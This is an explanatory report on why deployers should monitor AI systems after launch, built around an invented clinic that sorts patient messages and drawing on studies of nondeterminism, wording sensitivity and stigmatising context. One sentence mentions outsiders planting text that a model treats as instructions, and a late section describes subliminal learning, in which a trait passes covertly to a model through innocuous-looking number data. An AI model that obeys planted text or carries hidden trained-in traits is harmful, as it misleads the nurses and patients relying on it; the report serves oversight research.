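# Monitoring AI Systems in Use: Why Deployers Must Check for Malfunction and Misapplication

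## What does it mean for an AI system to malfunction or be misapplied, and who is involved?

Monitoring an AI system in use means checking whether it performs as well as it did in testing and whether people are using it for the job it was tested on. This concerns hospitals, banks, public agencies and anyone else who lets software trained on data influence decisions about people. Such software malfunctions, roughly speaking, when it performs worse than intended. People misapply it when they use it for something it is not fit for.

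### Written rules and learned patterns

A conventional program follows written rules. A programmer might write a rule that moves any patient message containing the words "chest pain" to the top of the queue, and the program will apply it even to a message that says "the chest pain is gone, thank you." When the result is wrong, somebody can find the line of code responsible. Rule-following methods are still widely used. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of navigation systems, which still work out routes this way. But rules work poorly when the input is varied and unpredictable, because nobody can write down every way in which a frightened person might describe a stroke.

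A statistical model learns from examples. To build one that sorts messages, developers collect thousands of old messages, ask nurses to label each one urgent or routine, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs match the nurses' labels as closely as possible. Stadelmann and colleagues write a model that assigns categories as f(x) = p(y|x), which means that it takes an input x, here a message, and returns the probability of an outcome y given that input. One message might come back as 0.83 urgent and 0.17 routine. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, similarly assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text, and software builds the answer by picking one after another.

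A drawing used by Stadelmann and colleagues, of a curve fitted through eleven points, shows the weakness of this method. The fitted curve follows the true one where the points are close together. In a wide gap between points, no data constrain the curve, yet it still gives a value for every position. A message unlike any training example falls in such a gap. The model still returns a probability, which may look no different from one based on ten thousand similar cases.

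Developers cannot predict a model's accuracy from theory, so they measure it on a test set, a batch of examples held back from training, and assume that future inputs will resemble those examples. They normally fix the model's parameters after training, so it does not learn from the cases it processes in use.

Some errors are therefore normal even in a good model, and a low error rate per image can mean a high error rate per item. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection model that is right on 95% of images. If a large item takes 30 images to cover and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong result for that item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 78.5%. In practice, errors on the same item probably cluster, which would lower that figure.

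### A clinic and its message sorter

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 patient messages a day and has bought a product that uses a language model to sort them into urgent and routine. Nurses read the urgent pile at once and the routine pile by the end of the next working day. On an ordinary day, 80 of the messages are truly urgent. In tests before launch, the product caught 90% of urgent messages. At that rate, it catches 72 of the 80 and misses eight.

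The clinic is invented, but real health organisations have built similar systems. Duke University's health innovation institute describes a language-model system, designed with triage nurses, that predicts where each incoming patient message should go (DIHI, 2026). In May 2022, Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation, added a message-labelling system to its Northern California patient records after training it on about 20,000 messages. Some of the labels mark messages that doctors should see quickly.

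The model is only one part of the system the clinic bought. It works with a prompt (the standing instructions sent with each message), data sources such as the patient's record, perhaps a tool that books a call back, a cut-off above which a score counts as urgent, and the nurses who read the piles. A change to any of these can change the results, even if the model stays the same.

*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the nearest real counterpart to the clinic, shows how much settings can change what a system is like to work with. The researchers took 2,000 messages that patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had sent to a care network in Virginia, Washington and Ohio. Three physicians, who could not see any AI output, judged whether each message pointed to a clinical hazard, and found hazards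 in 165 messages (8.2%). The researchers then ran thirteen tools over the same messages. Two of the tools were the same learned controller at different settings. At one setting it flagged ten messages and caught four of the 165 hazards. At the other it flagged 1,828 messages and caught 154. Neither setting would be much help to a nurse.

The effect of a change to an AI system can also depend on where the data comes from. Basu and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.7 eight similar, already labelled messages alongside each new one. In a set of cases that physicians had scripted, this raised the number of hazards the model caught from 22 to all 27. On real messages, it lowered the number from 49 to 36 out of 165.

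### Who is involved

Several parties stand between the training of a model and the patient.

- The **developer** builds a model or AI system and supplies it to others. Here it is the company that trained the language model. (EU law uses the word "provider".)
- The **integrator** builds a product on another company's model and sells it, in this case the firm that wrote the prompt, chose the cut-off and connected the model to the clinic's inbox.
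- The **deployer** uses the system in its own work or services. That is the clinic.
- A **user** is a person who works with the outputs, such as the nurse with the two piles.
- An **affected person** bears the consequences, whether or not they know that any AI is involved. The patients are affected people, and so is a child whose mother wrote the message.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Kaiser Permanente is both developer and deployer, because its own medical group designed the language models in its labelling system. The invented clinic is in a more awkward position because it did not train the model, may never have dealt with the company that did, and knows about the tests mainly from what the integrator passed on.

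### Malfunction and misapplication

Whether a system is malfunctioning or misapplied depends on its intended use, which is the task, users, population and conditions it was designed and tested for. The developer of a general-purpose language model leaves much of this unspecified, so the integrator and the deployer must specify it. The clinic's product is intended to sort patients' messages so that nurses read the urgent ones first.

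An AI system malfunctions when it performs worse than, or differently from, how it was intended to perform in a particular use. American device regulation has long used a similar definition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), which covers when hospitals and manufacturers must report harm from medical devices, defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its "performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim on the label, and the intended performance refers to the use for which the device is labelled or marketed.

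By this definition, the eight urgent messages that the clinic's system misses each day are errors but not a malfunction, because catching 90% matches its test results. A patient whose message was missed may disagree. But whether a statistical model has malfunctioned depends mostly on its error rate, so a single bad output is seldom enough to tell.

Now suppose that some months after launch the system starts to miss more urgent messages from patients who write in Spanish. These patients send ten of the clinic's 80 urgent messages a day. The system used to catch nine of those ten and now catches four, which is a serious malfunction for those patients. Across the whole clinic, the catch rate has fallen from 90% (72 of 80) to about 84% (67 of 80).

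Misapplication is the use of a system for a task, population or decision it is not fit for, even if it works as designed. Suppose the clinic's managers begin to set staffing by the urgency scores, scheduling fewer nurses on days when the scores tend to be low. If the scores are accurate probabilities, their sum is a fair estimate of how many urgent messages will arrive but a poor estimate of the total workload, because a routine mix-up over six prescriptions can take longer to handle than an emergency that ends in a call for an ambulance.

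Worse, the managers might refuse appointments to patients whose messages score below 0.1. When the system only sorts messages, a patient whose score is wrongly low waits longer, but a nurse still reads the message. If a low score means no appointment, there may be no later reading to correct the mistake. The model's error rate is the same in both cases, but the test that showed it was acceptable for sorting has very little bearing on refusing appointments.

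People can misapply an AI system without malice. *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, explains that the people who use a system probably understand it less well than its builders do and may not share their goals, so they will use it in ways the builders did not foresee.

Either kind of failure can occur without the other, as the clinic shows.

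| | Nurses use the scores to decide what to read first | Managers use the scores to refuse appointments |
|---|---|---|
| **The system catches urgent messages at the tested rate** | Neither: the system works, and at the job it was bought for | Misapplication only: accurate sorting, unfit decision |
| **The system misses urgent messages from Spanish-speaking patients** | Malfunction only: right job, worse performance | Both: the clinic turns away sick patients on scores that are wrong for their group |

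The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better model may fix the malfunction in the lower row, but it would not fix the managers' policy, which the clinic can correct only by stopping that use of the system. American device law does not always separate malfunction from misapplication. The reporting rules list user error and malfunction as separate causes of harm, but the eCFR, the online edition of the same federal code, defines "device failure" for post-market surveillance to include "any deviation from the device's performance specifications or intended use". Such a broad definition is useful for collecting reports but less useful for deciding what to fix.

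Whether a failure counts as malfunction or misapplication can also depend on the system's documentation. Basu and colleagues gave three language models the same safety-focused prompt and compared their performance on cases scripted by physicians and on real patient messages. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 22 of 27 scripted hazards and 49 of 165 real ones, GPT-5.5 caught 23 and 53, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught eight and three. Twenty-seven hazards is a small sample, and the patients were not typical even of Medicaid, averaging about four emergency department visits a year against roughly one for adults in the programme. But for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the drop from over 80% to around 30% is too large to attribute to chance.

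For sorting messages without a clinician, the researchers required a tool to catch at least 80% of the hazards and leave at least 80% of the harmless messages unflagged. No tool or combination in the study did both. One simple screen caught 85.5% of the hazards but flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages for clinicians to review.

Suppose a clinic had bought one of these models because of its results on the scripted cases. If the seller had offered it for messages from any patient, the model malfunctioned, because it fell short of that claim. If the seller had limited it to patients who write the way physicians script, the clinic misapplied it, even though the missed hazards are the same. When the statement of intended use is vague, the seller and the clinic can each blame the other with some justification.

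### Watching a system after launch

The fullest official account of monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It defines "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into "at least partial working operation", so a trial on one hospital ward or in one branch office counts. It defines "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. The definition excludes wider questions, such as how fast an industry is adopting AI.

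Rao and colleagues give monitoring three purposes, which translate readily to the clinic:

- **To validate that the system works reliably and as expected in real conditions.** The clinic would check whether the product still catches nine urgent messages in ten.
- **To track unforeseen outputs and drift**, drift being change over time in the inputs, in what counts as a correct answer, or in the system itself. The trouble with Spanish messages would come under this heading.
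- **To identify unexpected consequences of putting the system into a new or changing setting.** The managers' new use for the scores is one.

NIST sorts monitoring work into six categories. Most concern the system's own performance, security and compliance, but this last purpose also covers how people use it.

Monitoring is older than modern AI. By 2008, software engineers had begun to settle on common methods for checking programs throughout their working life, and they later adapted these methods to statistical models. Rao and colleagues judge that those tools cover only a small part of what more advanced systems need. Their document draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It records what practitioners and researchers reported and does not test whether monitoring catches failures. For the two smaller workshops, NIST chose people who already knew the field,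 so their agreement on the need for monitoring is unsurprising.

This report examines the thesis that testing before launch is not enough, so someone must monitor the system in use, and that the deployer is often best placed to do so. Rao and colleagues firmly support the need for monitoring but take no position on who should do it, listing "Who should do monitoring?" as an open question. The thesis would be wrong if good enough tests before launch could make monitoring unnecessary. Its claim about deployers would be wrong if developers, integrators or outside evaluators generally turned out to be better placed to find the failures than the organisations using the systems.

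## Why can the same input produce different outputs?

The clinic's system may answer "urgent" the first time it receives a message and "routine" the second, even though nobody has changed the model. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random. Rounding in the arithmetic also causes some variation, which can remain even after an engineer turns off the random picking.

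### From scores to words

As a language model builds an answer, it computes a score at each step for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature.

Suppose the clinic's model must answer with one word. For a certain message, "urgent" scores 2, "routine" scores 1 and everything else scores too low to matter. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "urgent" a 73% chance and "routine" 27%. The software then picks one at random using these probabilities, a step called sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line on which more likely words have longer segments. Over 100 runs, the system would label this message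 routine about 27 times.

Temperature resizes the segments without changing which is longest. At a temperature of 0.5, "urgent" rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token's segment grows to fill the whole line, so "temperature zero" means always taking the top token, which engineers also call greedy decoding. The setting matters more for long answers, because each token becomes part of the input for the next and an early difference can change everything after it.

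Many current models do not offer a temperature of zero, though it seems the obvious choice for a message sorter, which gains little from random draws. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two access routes, such as the developer's own service and a cloud platform. Of these fourteen services, eight rejected a temperature of zero, and another four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it.

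### Rounding, and the other requests on the server

Where temperature zero is available, the same input should in theory always give the same output. It often does not, and the reason starts with how computers add. They keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, explains the problem with numbers that keep only three digits. Take 1,230 + 4 + 4 under that rule:

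- From left to right, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again.
- With the small numbers first, 4 + 4 = 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

The same thing happens in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. In the more precise 32-bit format (FP32), both orders give the same result.

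A server handles requests in batches to make full use of its processors, and the order of addition can change with the size of the batch. When a batch is large, each processor core can do a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the parts. The last digits of a patient's score can therefore depend on how many other people's requests reached the server at the same moment.

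Researchers have disagreed about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel threads, and Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, give thread scheduling as one cause. Thinking Machines disputes that, because the usual operations in a running language model add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch. Later control runs in *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) favour Thinking Machines' view, since rerunning 60 prompts along an identical computing path changed none of the outputs. The variation that a clinic sees would then come mostly from changing traffic on somebody else's server.

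Differences in the last digits matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two runs reached the same point in an answer. "Know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in the other. Fu and colleagues explain why a token that is well ahead stays ahead. With two candidates, a small change in the gap between their scores moves the leading probability *p* by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times that change. Changing the gap by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 points, but one of 99% by only a tenth of a point.

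In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small model over 32,640 steps, first with each text alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed between the two runs at 62 steps, all of them among the 4.3% of steps where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart.

### How much outputs vary at temperature zero

Thinking Machines sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are true, so different text is not necessarily worse. The company then replaced the operations whose order of addition depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller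 model, a job that took 26 seconds with standard software took 42 to 55 seconds with the fix.

The effect on test scores can be large. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 hardware settings, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings. The standard deviation was zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles memory use and running time. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth 3.33 points and 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The 9-point figure mainly shows how much scores can vary on small tests of long reasoning, and is a poor estimate of the variation a clinic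 should expect.

Two studies isolated the effect of batch size. *Vega-Fafnir* (November 2026) compared 150 prompts run alone with the same prompts run in batches of four, and 104 of the outputs (69.3%) differed within 128 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of a small model's answers to school mathematics problems differed between a batch of one and a batch of 32. The top token changed at only 197 of about 30,000 steps (0.66%), but the answers averaged 119 tokens. If each token independently has a 0.66% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 119 tokens is 1 − (1 − 0.0066)¹¹⁹, or about 54%, which is enough to explain the share of answers that differed.

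A test can also miss the problem by chance. One model showed no batch effect on texts of 512 tokens, but it did on texts of 384 tokens in batches of eight and 16. An integrator who tested only the longer texts would have concluded that the system was perfectly repeatable.

### When the label changes

Most of this variation would not matter to the clinic if it affected only the wording. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that runs can differ as long as they agree on whatever the process depends on, which for the clinic is the label. Short labels vary less between runs than long answers do. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), reruns on busy servers changed the result for at most 1.5% of items in three classification tests, compared with 9.8% in a mathematics test with long answers.

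However, a model's score can change even when its label stays the same. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small text classifiers and changed only how the server ran them. In 32-bit arithmetic, a different batch size changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons. In BF16, it moved one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points, but that was an extreme case, and label changes were concentrated near ties. They also prove that a label cannot change if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the shift in probability. A message scored 0.83 urgent and 0.17 routine has a lead of 0.66, so its score would have to move by at least 0.33 before "routine" overtook "urgent". But if the clinic's cut-off for the urgent pile is 0.8, a drop of just over 0.03 is enough to put that message in the wrong pile.

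Commercial services sometimes give different labels to the same input. Suzuki sent each of fourteen services 70 requests to judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, and repeated every request five times on each of two days. Every service varied in some way, and twelve changed at least one label. Within a single day, services changed labels on between 0 and 18 of the 70 requests. Because most of the services did not run at temperature zero, these figures mix ordinary sampling with rounding. The one model that did, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed four labels through Anthropic's service and none through Amazon's. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same labels all day and then changed one or two the next day. Suzuki works for a company that sells a repeatable alternative, so the choice of test may not be neutral, but the counts are simple to check.

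Individual results can change even when the average barely does. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, studied prefix caching, in which a server stores its work on text that many requests share, such as the clinic's standing prompt. Turning it on changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers to school mathematics problems, depending on the model. Average accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and roughly as many went from wrong to right. If something like this happened at the clinic, the system would still catch 90% of urgent messages, but different patients would wait until the next day.

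### Rare failures

Because outputs vary randomly, a faulty system can also pass a test by chance. If a fault has probability *p* on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the clinic's system drops the second half of a message before scoring it in one run out of 100. An integrator who tries the system ten times has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of seeing the fault, so the test will probably miss it. After launch, when the system processes 1,000 messages a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

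More testing helps, but slowly. Even 100 runs would miss this fault 37% of the time, and rarer faults are even more likely to escape testing and appear in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial, then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. As a partial remedy, they estimate the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, then predict what will happen at a larger scale from how the highest probabilities grow as queries are added. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

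This supports testing before launch, since a developer can learn about some failures before they happen. But the developer must already know which behaviour to look for, and the nurses could not use a forecast of ten dropped messages a day to identify which messages would be dropped.

### Errors that cluster

The arithmetic above assumes that the fault occurs at random. Many errors do not, and an accuracy percentage is most misleading in those cases. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building systems around machine learning, contrasts models with the steel axles of a train. Axles break largely independently of one another, so engineers can treat breakages as chance events. A model tends to fail repeatedly on particular kinds of input. The chapter gives the example of a detector that looks for people on the tracks of a driverless railway. It is right 99.99% of the time but consistently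 fails to recognise wheelchair users. If one person in 10,000 near the tracks uses a wheelchair, a detector could miss every one of them, make no other mistake and still be 99.99% accurate.

Two versions of the clinic's system could both catch 90% of urgent messages but fail in different ways. In the first, every urgent message has a 10% chance of being missed on each run. The second always catches the same 72 of the day's 80 urgent messages and always misses the other eight, perhaps because those patients describe their symptoms in an unusual way. Running each message three times and taking the majority label would cut the first system's chance of a miss to 2.8% and its daily misses from eight to about two. The second system would still miss the same eight messages, even if the patients sent them again.

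Real systems fall somewhere between the two, and the overall percentage does not show where. Adding a second model as a check may help less than expected because, as *Planning for Mistakes* points out, models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. To find a cluster, somebody has to read through the errors and look for what the missed messages have in common. That is hard to do before launch if the test set contains few messages of the kind the system misses.

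### Would deterministic computing make monitoring unnecessary?

Better engineering can prevent the variation caused by sampling and rounding, so one could argue that a clinic with a perfectly repeatable system could test it once and leave it alone. Suzuki built a system for assessing documents that gave identical results for all 776 assessments when rerun, interrupted, reordered or moved to another machine with the same type of processor. In a test of its language model, the setting that made outputs independent of the batch added 18% to the running time, much less than the slowdown Thinking Machines reported a year earlier. A clinic that rents a commercial model could not install such a setting itself, but a supplier could.

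Repeatability is useful mainly because it makes diagnosis easier. An engineer can reproduce a reported error exactly, and if outputs differ after an update, the update is the cause. When Suzuki moved the system to a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed, and the stored records showed which ones and at what stage the difference began. If the system varied from run to run, an engineer would need many runs to separate the effect of the change from that variation.

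Determinism does not make the system right more often, as Suzuki points out, and the study did not measure how many of the 776 assessments were correct. If a repeatable version of the clinic's sorter misses eight urgent messages, it will miss the same eight every time. Repeatability also removes a warning sign, because disagreement between runs can flag a message the model is unsure about. An engineer can recover some of that information by deliberately varying the settings.

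Determinism guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, and patients rarely send exactly the same message. If one writes "chest feels tight" and another writes "my chest is feeling tight", a deterministic system may still sort the two messages into different categories.

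## What irrelevant or hidden factors can change an output?

When an AI system sorts messages by urgency, a change of phrasing alone can move a message from the urgent pile to the routine one, so its sender waits longer. Wording is one example of a non-obvious influence, which is something that changes an output without users expecting or seeing it. Such influences can come from the message itself, other text the model receives with it, training, and text that outsiders plant.

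All of these factors are hard to notice because seeing their influence requires comparing two outputs, and a nurse sees only one. A message in the routine pile looks the same whether the system sorted it by the patient's symptoms or by their slang. The nurse can disagree with the label, but can't tell from it what label the same patient would have received if they had written differently.

### The wording of the message

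A language model receives a patient's message as a sequence of tokens, all of which feed into the same calculation. Nothing in that calculation separates the symptoms from the way the patient describes them. Training also reinforces any pattern that helps predict the examples. If most training messages with exclamation marks came from people with minor complaints, the model can learn to treat an exclamation mark as a sign of a minor complaint.

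Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured how much wording matters in medical triage. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,954 cases from four collections, including posts from a Reddit forum where patients ask doctors for advice. One rewrite swapped the patient's gender and another removed it. For cases that contained a patient's own message, two more rewrites made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. With the originals, this gave 6,232 scenarios.

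Five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each scenario: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test or referral. They gave 226,191 responses in all. Ten physicians supplied 7,356 annotations on a subset of the scenarios, and none saw two versions of the same case. The correct answer was the majority answer of three physicians on the original version.

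On the original text, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians 90.5%. When the text was rewritten in a colourful tone, GPT-4o lost 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. DeepSeek-R1-32B lost more than 12 points under every kind of rewrite. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest score on the original text but never lost more than 3.6 points. A buyer who compared only the scores on the original text would have ranked it last and missed its stability under rewriting.

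A rewrite may change the medicine as well as the tone, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, accuracy on these cases changed by +0.8 points for the physicians, −3.6 for GPT-4o, −3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, −1.3 for MedGemma, −13.0 for Qwen and −14.2 for DeepSeek. The physicians' figure is close to zero almost by construction, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians' majority answer was stable, so the informative result is that the models' accuracy still fell. GPT-4o's 3.6 points do not correct the 10.1, because 3.6 is an average over four kinds of rewrite and 10.1 is the result for the kind that lowered its accuracy most.

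The study has other weaknesses. It measures accuracy by agreement with physicians, not by patient outcomes. This measure also favors the physicians, because their own votes set the correct answers. With three voters and a yes-or-no question, their average accuracy on the originals cannot fall below 67%. The accuracy figures for each tone rest on at most 223 cases, and a model wrote the rewrites, so they may not resemble what upset or hesitant patients send. Getting the same yes-or-no answer from the physicians does not prove that a rewrite was medically equivalent to the original. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

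*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, also included typos and extra white space, which imitate patients with limited English or little practice with computers. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, all nine kinds of change made the four models 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage at home, and colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7 percent more errors for female patients, even after the researchers removed every gender cue.

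In the 2025 study, altered messages led to less care. But in the 2026 study, most of the models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency. A clinic therefore cannot tell from these studies whether such changes will make its own system recommend more care or less.

Newer models may cope better with ordinary patient language. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 60 triage cases in their original exam-like form and again as a patient might write them. When the models had to answer both versions with a single letter, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.8% on the original to 84.4% on the patient's version. This weakens the case that informal wording harms current models in general. But it does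 not directly test the 2026 finding, because the rewrites aimed for a plausible patient's voice rather than added emotion or doubt, and average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change in both directions.

Machine-written rewrites can be unreliable. In the same study, a physician checked all 60 and found that eight had altered the urgency or the content, and the researchers replaced them.

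### The text around the message

The clinic's model processes the message together with the standing prompt and perhaps the patient's record or an earlier exchange. The nurse may never see most of this text, and would have no particular reason to suspect that a sentence a colleague wrote in the record three years ago had affected the output.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how such sentences affect nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote a neutral clinical note for each of four conditions that often attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced neutral phrases with doubtful, blaming or insulting ones, but kept vital signs and laboratory results identical. In one pair, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" on it. Each model chose among four treatment options,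 which the researchers scored from 0 (most dismissive) to 100 (most comprehensive).

All nine models shifted towards less intensive treatment. A single stigmatising sentence changed decisions significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. By comparison, changing the patient's name, age, gender or race made little difference. A clinic that tested its system only by swapping names could conclude that the system treats everyone alike and miss the much stronger influence of stigmatising language.

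Some of the paired phrases arguably differ in content as well as attitude, though. "Poor effort" in a movement test and movement "limited by discomfort" are different observations, and a doctor who trusted the note might reasonably act on the difference. The conditions were also chosen for their stigma, so the size of the effect probably does not carry over to conditions without it, such as a sprained ankle.

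Other people's opinions, when included in a patient's message, can change an AI system's triage advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues later reused. In borderline cases, 13.3% of answers (32 of 240) shifted when the message said that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, compared with 3.3% (8 of 240) when it did not. Thirty of the 32 shifted answers were still medically acceptable. The patient's race and sex had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a meaningful one. For example, the difference in missed urgency between Black and white patients could have been anywhere from about −8 to +14 percentage points.

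In that test, the product displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses for a patient who reported suicidal thoughts. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same account, the banner appeared in none of 16 responses. Normal laboratory results do not make suicidal thoughts less serious, and nobody reading only the second set of responses could have known that a banner was missing.

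The format of the answer can also change the output. Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent one asthma emergency to five models 25 times each, first requiring a letter from A to D and then allowing free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 letter answers and in all 25 free-text ones. GPT-5.2 went from four to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from six to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. But across the four emergency cases in the full set, answers recommended less than emergency care more often in free text (50%) than in the original letter format (17%). Part of that gap came from scoring, because every free-text failure was advice to be seen the same day, which the graders placed one level too low. If the integrator tested the clinic's model in one format and the product uses another, the test result may not carry over.

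#### Earlier answers

A model's own previous answer can also change how it responds to a new fact. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide treatment priority between two patients. In the basic case, treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and 82.5% for Person B, and success would give either about 20 years of healthy life, so the expected gain was about 17 years for A and 16.5 for B. The researchers then asked again, adding one sentence, such as that B was the main carer for a family and A was not.

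They ran this second step both with the model's first answer still in the conversation and in a new conversation containing the full case and the added sentence. The facts were identical, so the added sentence should have had the same effect both times. The effect differed significantly in 16 of 32 combinations of model and personal attribute. Chance alone would produce one or two such differences at the usual 95% threshold.

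In 11 of the 16, the shift towards Person B was larger when the earlier answer was present. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly showed the opposite pattern, as if the first answer anchored it. Repeating the case word for word, or adding an irrelevant detail about case numbers, produced no significant change, so a second question was not enough by itself to cause the shift. The researchers suggest that the models treat new information as a hint that it should matter.

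The experiment is artificial, and the researchers do not expect hospitals to use such prompts. The two patients also had nearly equal expected benefit. A larger gap reduced the shifts, and at five years they disappeared. But records do arrive in pieces. Suppose the clinic's system scores a message, then scores it again in the same conversation after a clerk fills in the patient's occupation. The second score may differ from the one the system would have given if the record had been complete from the start.

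Outsiders can also plant text in a message, document or web page that the model treats as an instruction, while the nurse sees only the resulting label.

### Traits picked up in training

Other influences enter the system before the clinic buys it. A model can learn misleading patterns from its training examples, and someone could in principle find those patterns by reading the examples. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger case, which they called subliminal learning, in which a model picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to that trait.

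In the experiment, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to love, for example, cats. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discard any output that contains anything else. They fine-tune (further train) a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats far more often than before, although anyone inspecting the training data would have found only numbers.

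*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar shift, and if it is the same model as the teacher, the shift makes it like cats too. In a different model the same direction has a different effect, which would explain why the trait generally fails to pass between different models.

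How worrying this is depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that in open models, whose parameters anyone can download, the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found that the trait passed to student models only with low-rank training.

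The effect also weakened when the standing prompt differed between training and testing. In one setting, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The figure was only 19.9% when the test used a different standing prompt from training, and 12.9% when it used none.

An artifact of LoRA can still matter in practice, because LoRA is cheap and popular and an integrator that adapts a model for clinics may well use it. Nief and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect was strongest and most consistent in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose the training method, so it is unclear whether their conclusion holds for those models.

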